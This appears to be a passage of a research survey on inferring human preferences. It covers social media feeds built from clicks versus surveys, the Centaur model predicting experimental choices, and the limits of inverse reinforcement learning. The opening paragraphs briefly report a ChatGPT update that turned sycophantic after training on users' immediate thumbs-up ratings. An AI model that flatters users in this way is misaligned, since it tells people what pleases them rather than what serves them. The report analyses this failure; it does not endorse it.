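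A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than to a click, since the user is deliberately judging the answer. This case differs from those in which a system learned the wrong thing about what people want from their behaviour. The problem here was that people judged the answer immediately. Someone who asks whether to resign tomorrow may approve of an enthusiastic yes, and judge it very differently after six months without a salary. Asking people what they think is therefore not enough to find out what they would endorse on reflection, because the timing of the question also matters.

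The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings specifically, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment, and it hasn't published data on how many users disliked the update. Some may have preferred it. As OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, no single default could suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

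### The case for behavioural data

Platforms have good reasons to rely on behaviour. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a workshop where staff from seven large platforms agreed that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so people who keep returning are probably getting something they value. This argument is weaker if they open the app out of habit.

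A company can record every click, but it can survey people about only a tiny fraction of posts before they get annoyed, so it has to predict their answers for the rest. One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variance. Some of the shortfall must be noise in the answers, but a feed that relied only on such predictions would still be much less personal than the one Milli and colleagues simulated. Few people use controls such as "see less like this", so these provide little data too.

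People may also give idealised answers. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said that they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they curated resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They may have been describing the reader they would like to be, much as survey respondents promise more money than they pay. Or they may sincerely want better news but get distracted by lower-quality news.

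An experiment on Facebook offers some evidence that users' stated preferences are sincere. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, gave users a simple interface that prompted them to choose their news sources actively. The sources they followed became less partisan and closer to their stated preferences, and the effect on partisanship lasted. The experiment also affected their news consumption outside Facebook, which they would have had little reason to change if their stated preferences had been only for show. Part of the gap between what people say and what they do may therefore exist because they had no easy way to choose.

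A small share of users produces most of the engagement, so an algorithm trained on clicks learns disproportionately from them. Researchers can instead survey a random sample of users, although some won't answer. They can also ask what a click meant. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys might be interested in the awards, the artist or the dress.

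Measuring behaviour over a longer period can correct some of the errors that come from relying on clicks. Facebook relaxed its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted trashy and tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a comparison group within three months. Either company would have reached the wrong conclusion if it had judged its change after three or four weeks.

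So in practice, the main choice is how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in some way, and Instagram employees writing in Lawfare defend recommendation systems by arguing that they use survey responses as well as engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, however, calls this use of surveys "far from pervasive".

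### Letting people describe the feed they want

Language models also let people describe in writing what they want, and a model then sorts posts accordingly. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe a feed they would like on Bluesky, a network that lets users install their own ranking algorithms. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose and details they might have overlooked, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a feed of light-hearted jokes. The others received similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions themselves. A system then used each description to select and rank real posts.

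Of those who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their original description, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. Preferences were split almost evenly among those who worked alone, so the interview questions seem to have mattered more than a second try. This fits Ellis and Huang's finding that people leave a great deal out of their instructions to an AI agent. The interview helped most when people's first descriptions had left out their more specific or unusual preferences.

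People may also need to correct a feed once they have seen it. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people try three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed, from simple to elaborate. Their experience depended more on whether they could check and correct the results than on how elaborate the controls were.

These studies were short, and a feed that people prefer in a one-off comparison may not be one they are glad to have after several months. Longer field experiments have mostly tested feeds that researchers considered good for people. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used a browser extension that left their feeds alone or re-ranked them in one of five ways, for example by promoting posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. Over six months around the 2024 US election, the new rankings slightly reduced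 hostility between supporters of the two parties. People with re-ranked feeds spent about 20 seconds a day more on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, and they reported slightly worse experiences on social media. A feed can therefore be better for society by the researchers' measure, and hold people's attention on at least one platform, without improving users' experience.

A different design did better on this point. Northwestern University (2026) reports that, in a two-month experiment, a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and likely toxic posts reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

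In a long trial of feeds built from people's own descriptions, the feeds could also shape the preferences they are supposed to serve, a problem that *Constructive Alignment* raises. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. To tell whether a feed had learned people's tastes or changed them, researchers would need to record what its users wanted at the start, and also ask people who never had the feed to judge it.

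## Centaur and the prediction of behaviour in experiments

A social media company seldom knows why someone clicked, or what they might have clicked on instead. In a psychological experiment, researchers control which options each person sees and what each choice earns, so they can check more precisely what a model has learned. Until recently, though, they had too few recorded choices to train a large model.

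### What networks learned from gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues had online workers choose between pairs of gambles for real money. The dataset, known as choices13k, has about 13,000 choice problems, of which the team analysed 9,831. The largest earlier collection had fewer than 300. For each pair, a model had to predict what share of people would choose gamble A.

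A neural network without constraints can fit almost any pattern, but it is hard to interpret, so the team also built networks constrained to follow a particular theory. In one, the value of a gamble was the sum of u(payoff) × probability, as expected utility theory requires, but the network could learn any utility function u from the data. Another could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. Training each network meant searching a whole family of theories, so its score shows roughly how well the best theory in that family could do.

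| What the value of a gamble can depend on | Pairs where the model named the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Its payoffs and their probabilities (expected utility) | 81.4% |
| Its payoffs and a distorted version of their probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.3% |
| The same, with distortions that vary from pair to pair (mixture of theories) | 84.2% |
| Anything about either gamble (unconstrained network) | 84.8% |

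The utility functions that the networks learned looked much like those economists had proposed, with each extra dollar adding less utility than the one before. The classic theories wrongly assume that people value each gamble without regard to the alternative. Predictions improved markedly when the model allowed the payoffs of one gamble to affect how people valued the payoffs of the other.

Peterson and colleagues tried to express this in a form that people can read, with a model called the mixture of theories. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight, and two ways of weighting probabilities. For each pair of gambles, a network sets the blend of utility functions and the blend of probability weightings, based mainly on the best and worst payoffs and how widely the payoffs vary. A $20 loss may therefore count for no more than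 a $20 gain in one pair and for much more in another.

Context effects like those that De Peuter and colleagues modelled can therefore arise even without a third option, which is a problem for any system that learns with the logistic model. But the error is modest, since even expected utility identified which gamble was more popular 81.4% of the time, only 3.4 percentage points less often than the unconstrained network. The mixture model also improved predictions for individuals only modestly. When fitted to each participant, it had an average squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

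The approach also works when people have to anticipate each other. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) used more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games, and its network again predicted choices better than the leading theories.

### Giving the machine a theory

When trained on as little data as earlier studies had, Peterson and colleagues' networks did worse than theories written by people. The best of these theories was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes BEAST as simulating a person who values each option by adding its estimated average payoff, the mean of up to three outcomes they imagine, and some random error. Sometimes they imagine outcomes unrealistically, by treating all outcomes as equally likely, considering only whether they would gain or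 lose, or expecting the worst. For example, a ticket that has a 1% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing is worth $1 on average, but someone who treats the two outcomes as equally likely will imagine winning half the time, which could explain why people overpay for long shots.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) tested BEAST against other approaches in an open competition. Entrants could train their models on 210 choice problems and had to predict the results for 60 new ones. The winner of the 20 entries used gradient boosting, the method that worked best on Belgian beers, with BEAST's predictions among its inputs. An entry based on BEAST with no machine learning came second and was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th.

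The organisers scored each entry by how many people's choices one would need to average to predict the next person's choice equally well. The winner's score was about 24, the runner-up's 23 and the theory-free entry's 15. The average choice of a thousand people would therefore have beaten them all. A model is still useful because it can predict choices in problems that nobody has faced yet, for which there are no choices to average.

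A theory was bound to help with only 210 examples. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on two large datasets in a later paper of the same name. The hybrid of BEAST and gradient boosting predicted choices more accurately than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. In experimental settings it had not been trained on, it was also more accurate than predictions carried over directly from people's choices in other settings.

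Models trained only on data have serious difficulty with new settings. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained one network on the choices of online workers in choices13k and another on choices made in a laboratory. Each did much worse on the other's data. On new problems, the laboratory-trained network had an average squared error of 0.005 for laboratory participants and 0.028 for online workers.

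The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. In nearly all such cases, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, but as few as 62% of online workers did. Thomas and colleagues could explain more than half of the laboratory-trained network's extra error by assuming that about 28% of the online workers guessed and that the rest chose less reliably than people in the laboratory. Under these assumptions, only 76% of online workers would choose an option that 95% of laboratory participants choose.

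So a network that reproduces a population's average choices very accurately also reproduces the noise from people who weren't paying attention. This noise moves the share of people choosing each gamble towards one half but seldom changes which gamble is more popular. It would be a bigger problem for a system that uses the shares to estimate how strongly people prefer one option, as the logistic model does.

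### How much is there to predict?

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a way to allow for people's inconsistency when scoring a model, which is to measure the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

Completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

Suppose a coin toss predicts people's choices with an average squared error of 0.25, a theory reduces this to 0.21, and no model with the same information could do better than 0.20. The theory has removed only 16% of the error, but its completeness is 0.04/0.05, or 80%. A better theory would hardly improve the predictions. Learning something new about the people or their situation would help more.

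Nobody knows the lowest possible error, so researchers usually estimate it with a flexible machine learning model. If that model has too little data, it will miss some patterns, and the theory will look more complete than it is. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several studies have found economic models to be nearly complete, but notes that more data might change this. A flexible theory can also score well just because it could fit anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits made-up data.

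Sifar and Srivastava (2022) compared 16 influential models of risky choice and found it very difficult to improve on simple expected utility theory in predicting average choices between described gambles. They also found that the models matched people's choices more closely than people matched their own choices on another occasion. This can happen when a model ignores people's occasional lapses.

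### One model for 160 experiments

BEAST and the mixture of theories predict only choices between gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one model for any experiment that can be described in words. They wrote out the data from 160 experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The experiments cover gambling, memory, sorting objects into learned categories and many other topics. For example, a transcript from a slot-machine experiment contains the instructions, followed by which machine one participant chose on each turn and how much it paid.

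The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, on these transcripts and called the result Centaur. At each choice in a transcript, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training raises the probability of the answer the participant gave and ignores the rest of the text, so the model learns to predict people's answers rather than the instructions. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. They went through the data only once because further training made the model fit the training participants too closely.

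The measure of fit is the average penalty across choices, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice actually made. The penalty is −ln(0.8), or 0.22, if the model gave that choice 80%, and 1.61 if it gave 20%. Always giving each of two options 50% results in an average of 0.69. The table shows the average penalties in four tests, with the equivalent typical probability in brackets.

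| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| A new cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| A third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants. They compared Centaur with 14 established models, each designed for particular kinds of experiment, and Centaur did better in all but one experiment.

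The second test used a game in which people choose a spaceship that usually flies to one planet and occasionally to another, then look for treasure where it lands. Centaur was trained on the spaceship version, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The third test gave people three slot machines. Centaur's training data included experiments with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model, with settings from a two-machine experiment, barely beat random guessing, which would give each machine a probability of 33%.

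The last test was on logical reasoning, which was not in Centaur's training, and shows that training on other experiments improved its predictions here too. The test included no cognitive model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the predictions were good. Centaur also did well in six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. A smaller version, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, did less well in unfamiliar experiments.

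The comparison with cognitive models favours Centaur. Psychologists normally fit a cognitive model separately to each person, but here each model used one set of parameters for everyone. Centaur's parameters are also the same for everyone, but it can pick up a person's habits from earlier in the transcript. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out the cognitive models' disadvantage in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, although they used the same procedure in their own tests for consistency.

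Much of the behaviour Centaur predicts does not involve a utility judgement. Remembering a list or working out a hidden rule has a right answer, and in most of the slot-machine games everyone wants more points. Centaur's only information about a person is their choices in one session, whereas simulations of named individuals start with far more. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data largely lack information such as age and personality, and that the participants are disproportionately western, educated and well-off. Centaur's results are therefore good evidence that a model can predict an individual's next choice from their previous ones, but weak evidence about how tastes differ between people or cultures.

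### Shortcuts and altered instructions

Since people often repeat themselves, a model could predict many choices from a transcript without using the instructions or the rewards. If someone stays with the same slot machine on 90% of turns, a model that always assigns a 90% probability to the machine they chose last would have an average penalty of 0.33, which is better than Centaur's overall average of 0.44. Such a model would contain no information about what the person wants, and it would fail whenever the person had a reason to change.

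In 2025, Wei Liu and Nai Ding altered Centaur's instructions to test whether it was following the task, in one case telling it to give a particular answer every time. Centaur largely kept giving the answers it had learned to predict from people in the original task. Liu and Ding concluded that it fits patterns in the data and has a limited understanding of instructions.

There is a less damaging explanation for part of this. If a transcript shows a participant ignoring an instruction for 50 turns, the best prediction is that they will ignore it on the next one. Centaur's training also did little to teach it to use strange instructions, because the participants had all received sensible ones. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the altered instructions to real people and checking whether Centaur predicts how their behaviour changes.

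The magic carpet test also doesn't show whether Centaur uses the text of the problems. The underlying game was the same, so a model that ignored the story and used only the choices and rewards would have passed. The logical reasoning test is better evidence that Centaur uses the text, because a participant's earlier answers are little help in predicting which answer they will find convincing next.

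This criticism is directly relevant to whether a machine can reproduce utility judgements. Using someone's earlier choices is legitimate, and it worked well for Ellis and Huang's agent. But a shopping agent that learned only to repeat a customer's last order would get most weeks right and still make the wrong purchase when the price doubled.

### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

Binz and colleagues also suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting anyone. Centaur would have to generate all of a participant's choices itself, which is harder than predicting a real person's choices one at a time. When it predicts a real person's choice wrongly, the error doesn't carry over to the next prediction, because the transcript records what the person actually chose. In a simulation, the model's own choices go into the transcript, so a small bias can grow.

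Namazova and colleagues tested this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. People usually change machines within several turns of the swap. Centaur's choices often shifted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Llama without the extra training behaved more plausibly, although it was worse at predicting individual choices. Namazova and colleagues compared the models with a simulated learner instead of real participants, which weakens the test.

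The other two tests used human data. In one, called the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines for either one turn or six. With six turns, people experiment more at first, because they can use what they learn later. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its simulated players didn't show this pattern. In the other, a card-sorting test, people have to discover a hidden rule that changes without warning. This test was not in Centaur's training data, and Centaur made many more errors than people, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

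Binz and colleagues had also run simulations of the horizon task, with better results. Centaur's average reward was 54.1, against 52.8 for people, and it explored to a similar degree. The similar rewards don't conflict with Namazova and colleagues' results, since players can earn the same amount with different patterns of choices, but the two teams' findings on exploration are harder to reconcile. In the spaceship game, Binz and colleagues report that the simulated players differed from one another much as people do. Some repeated choices that had been rewarded, some planned ahead using their knowledge of where each ship usually goes, and others mixed the two.

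This criticism is a serious obstacle to replacing a survey or an experiment with simulated people, because the model would then produce the whole spread of answers and the researchers would have no human data to check them against. It does not rule out predicting a customer's next choice from a record of their real choices.

### A predictor without a theory

The most philosophical criticism is that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, just as aeroplanes and birds fly in different ways. Training a model to match people's choices will make it match them, whatever mechanism it uses.

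They support this with an experiment on the spaceship game. Other language models, with no special training on the game but able to look up information about its structure, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur in some comparisons. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, but Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without the special training could also match people's brain activity closely.

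Binz and colleagues would accept some of this, since they describe turning Centaur into a theory of the mind as the next step, and they give an example of how to begin. In an experiment on consumer choice, people picked one of two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated it positively. DeepSeek-R1, an AI reasoning model, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert.

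They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of misfit that also penalises complexity, the formula's score fell from 181.7 to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5. The new formula fits on one line, and readers can see from it how much people care about the number of ratings and about who gave them.

Whether Centaur works like a mind has no direct bearing on whether it can reproduce a judgement. Da Pelo and colleagues' experiment might even be good news for someone who only wants predictions, because it suggests that a general-purpose model with the right information may predict well enough without special training.

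A theory still has practical uses. It can predict behaviour in situations the data don't cover, as BEAST did, and it can help separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, which a list of predicted choices can't do.

More recent work tends to combine the two approaches. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) begins with a mathematical theory of how people infer a rule from examples. Given the numbers 8, 80 and 48, the theory assigns a probability of 89% to the rule "multiples of 8". The researchers train a neural network to imitate the theory and then train it further on people's answers, so it keeps the theory's general structure but can learn where people depart from it. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* uses neural networks inside a traditional model of learning from rewards.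 The resulting model predicts people's choices well, and researchers can still interpret it.

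## Inferring what an imperfect agent wants from its behaviour

Centaur predicts what people will choose but doesn't explain what they are trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer this from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a computer searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

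Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, but economists had started working on much the same problem in the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations. A common version applies the logistic model from the start of this report to each action's long-run value, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The computer adjusts the reward function until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

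Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This is the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. Recommendations based on the inferred trade-offs improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. A reward function is more useful here than a list of past routes because a program can use it to plan a new route when a bridge closes.

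### Three sources of ambiguity

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, partly because rewards have no natural zero point or unit. More data can't remove this ambiguity, but the ambiguity is harmless because changing the zero point or unit doesn't change which actions the rewards favour in any situation. Amin and Singh (2016) call it representational unidentifiability in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

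A more serious ambiguity arises when the observer has seen the agent in too few situations. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that square y, which lies on some of those paths, is also rewarding, but less so. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, y must be worth something. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 20%, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) of what x is worth.

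Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any environment can remove this ambiguity quickly. The observer first finds the best and worst outcomes by offering choices between pairs. For every other outcome, the observer then offers a choice between getting it for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds after each answer. Each answer halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten rounds are enough to locate a reward to within about a thousandth of the range. Real observers have less control over the environment. In a simulation where the observer could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, the largest reward was 10, and the best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of its worst square by more than 5. Choosing a series of mazes reduced the error.

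All of this assumes that the agent always takes the best available action. People don't, so an observer also has to work out how they go wrong. If the observer doesn't know this, what they want stays ambiguous no matter how many mazes the observer watches them in.

### Four accounts of someone who eats sweets

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting a person into two parts. The reward function R describes what she wants. The planner p describes how she turns what she wants into action, including all her biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy π, which is what she does in every possible situation:

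p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose a woman keeps a bag of sweets in her desk, eats some every afternoon and says she wants to stop. Here are four possible explanations of her behaviour.

| Account | Reward for eating | Reward for not eating | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes sweets | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| She is anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
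| She has no goals | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards |
| She is weak-willed | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward, except when sweets are within reach |

In all four, she eats the sweets. What she says doesn't settle the matter either, because speaking is also behaviour. One can define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. It rewards her for eating sweets at four o'clock and for telling a colleague who asks that she wants to stop. A perfectly rational person with that reward function would act and talk exactly as she does.

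For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R, because one possible planner ignores R and always outputs π. Her behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible reward function, including a love of sweets and a hatred of them.

Every account also has a mirror image, in which all the rewards are reversed and the planner reverses them back before doing anything else. In the mirror image of the weak-willed account, for example, she wants to eat sweets. The two reversals cancel out, so an account and its mirror image predict the same behaviour in every situation, and observing her in new situations can't tell them apart.

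### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether the same preference rules out strange accounts of an agent's behaviour. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Any account that specifies a planner and a reward function also specifies the policy, since a few more lines of code can apply the planner to the reward function. So no account can be much simpler than the policy. But the account without goals needs only the policy and a few lines of code that ignore the rewards and follow it. If the shortest program for her behaviour were a million bits long, every account would need at least roughly a million bits, and this one would need hardly any more. The same is true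 of the account that rewards her for whatever she does. These accounts, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are therefore about as simple as any account can be. A mirror image is about as simple as the original, because it takes very little code to reverse the rewards twice.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any account people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify exactly how far each bias distorts each choice. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Slovic and Tversky asked about the Allais choices in 1974, people differed on which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing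 an argument.

This part is a conjecture and may be wrong. Perhaps the shortest program for her behaviour represents what she wants and then applies her biases, because her brain does something similar. The reasonable account would then be about as simple as the policy. But it would only tie with the degenerate accounts and with its own mirror image, so we still couldn't pick it out by its simplicity. A less important qualification is that complexity depends on the programming language, though inventing a language in which the true account is very short would require already knowing that account. Another is that penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the degenerate accounts either.

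### What the result means for an assistant

Suppose an AI assistant must either restock the woman's drawer with sweets or empty it, and each option could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The assistant's regret is the value lost by not choosing the better option. It can be as high as 2, for example if the assistant restocks the drawer when restocking is worth −1 and emptying is worth 1. If the assistant tosses a coin, its average regret in the worst case is 1, and no other rule can guarantee less.

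Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this bound, which Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever an assistant does, some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out gives it at least half the largest possible regret. The bound covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that assistants will usually do so badly, and someone who is willing to treat some reward functions as far-fetched can expect to do much better.

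The theorem doesn't limit how well behaviour can be predicted. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the person perfectly, and show that this isn't enough to identify what she wants. All the accounts of the woman with the sweets predict the same behaviour, so a program can forecast her snacking without choosing between them. The theorem is therefore no evidence against the accuracy of a model like Centaur, or against the claim that machines can reproduce the judgements people express.

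People often infer rewards, though, because they need predictions about situations with no data. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has been very high for so long that past data can't show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to infer what they want. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would make most people better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. A mistake about the reward function could make such a prediction wrong.

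### Assuming how people go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone can't justify them. Most people who heard about the woman with the sweets would call her weak-willed, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

IRL usually assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, as in the logistic model. This rules out the anti-rational account and the account without goals, but it also rules out weakness of will. If she eats sweets on 95 afternoons out of 100, the model implies that eating them is worth ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 units, more to her than not eating them, and observing more afternoons at the same rate only narrows the estimate.

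A better model would include her impatience. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study people who discount hyperbolically, counting a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its value. In their example, joining a gym has a utility of −1, exercising has a utility of −16, and the benefits, which come one step later, have a utility of 30. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

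What she does next depends on how she deals with this conflict. If she is resolute, she keeps to the original plan and exercises. If she is naive, she joins the gym and then goes home. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would go home and never joins. An observer who didn't know which kind of person she was could infer the wrong reward function from any of these outcomes.

An observer can know exactly how someone discounts and deals with the conflict and still be unable to infer what she wants. Suppose the observer knows that she is naive and discounts hyperbolically. The table compares the rewards above with a second set, under which she enjoys joining the gym but cares little about being fit.

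| | Cares a lot about fitness | Cares little about fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Benefits, one step later | 30 | 1 |
| Value of joining, as she sees it beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, as she sees it once she has joined | −1 | −1 |
| Exercise and its benefits, without discounting | 14 | −0.5 |

She joins the gym and goes home in both cases, and because the values she acts on are identical, even thousands of noisy choices would look the same. But an assistant meant to help her by her own standards, without the impatience, should get her to the gym in one case and leave her alone in the other. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any environment with a fixed time limit. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour under the agent's discounting rule but calls for different behaviour under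 another rule, unless the two rules treat the first step of delay alike.

The proof concerns one environment at a time, so observing her in another can help. A trainer could ask her to make a binding decision today about tomorrow's session. If each step is a day, exercising tomorrow is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to her if she cares about fitness and −1.5/2 + 1/3, or about −0.4, if she doesn't, so she would commit only in the first case. Once the observer has the right model of her irrationality, observing her in more situations can reduce the remaining ambiguity.

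No model of human error will be exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred rewards become seriously misleading. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of people's biases can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that these errors shrink as the models improve. This is encouraging because it means engineers can use psychologists' models of bias before they are complete.

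A known bias can even make an agent's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent that can head for one of two prizes by passing near a hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals which one is larger. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents that are still learning what to do. If the observer knows only that an agent's average losses from mistakes eventually vanish, its behaviour reveals only its favourite action in each situation. If the agent also chooses by the logistic rule, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, because how often the agent makes each mistake shows how much reward the mistake loses.

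### When people don't notice what matters

Most chatbots learn from comparisons, and the people making them may overlook important differences. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models this by making a rater's preference depend on attention as well as reward:

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

The default covers habits such as favouring the longer answer. If raters split evenly between two answers about a medicine, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a dangerous error that few people noticed. The logistic model rates the answers as equally good in both cases. More votes can't distinguish the two cases, because with suitable defaults any set of rewards fits the votes perfectly. Even if the observer knows how attentive the raters were, halving their attention roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell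 which answer is better.

Uneven attention can also put the answers in the wrong order. Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair. But when Xing fits the logistic model to equal numbers of each comparison, the model ranks B above A because B beats C so often.

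Xing looked for inconsistencies like this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes can't be represented by any single set of scores, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The excess is small, and uneven attention may not be the cause because, as Xing notes, pooling different voters and questions can produce the same pattern.

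*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β, the parameter for how reliably people choose the better option, in comparisons where biases are likely to distort their judgement. Training then gives those comparisons less weight. This should limit the effect of the biases, provided that someone can tell which comparisons are affected.

### Using other evidence

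The most obvious way to find out whether the woman wants to stop eating sweets is to ask her. Her answer helps only if the observer makes the normative assumption that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is fairly safe, and if she says she wants to stop, it makes the weak-willed account much more likely than the opposite account. It must allow for exceptions, because people overstate what they would pay and leave a great deal out of their instructions. The observer could check her sincerity by seeing whether she would pay to have the sweets taken away, but this also assumes that she pays for things she wants.

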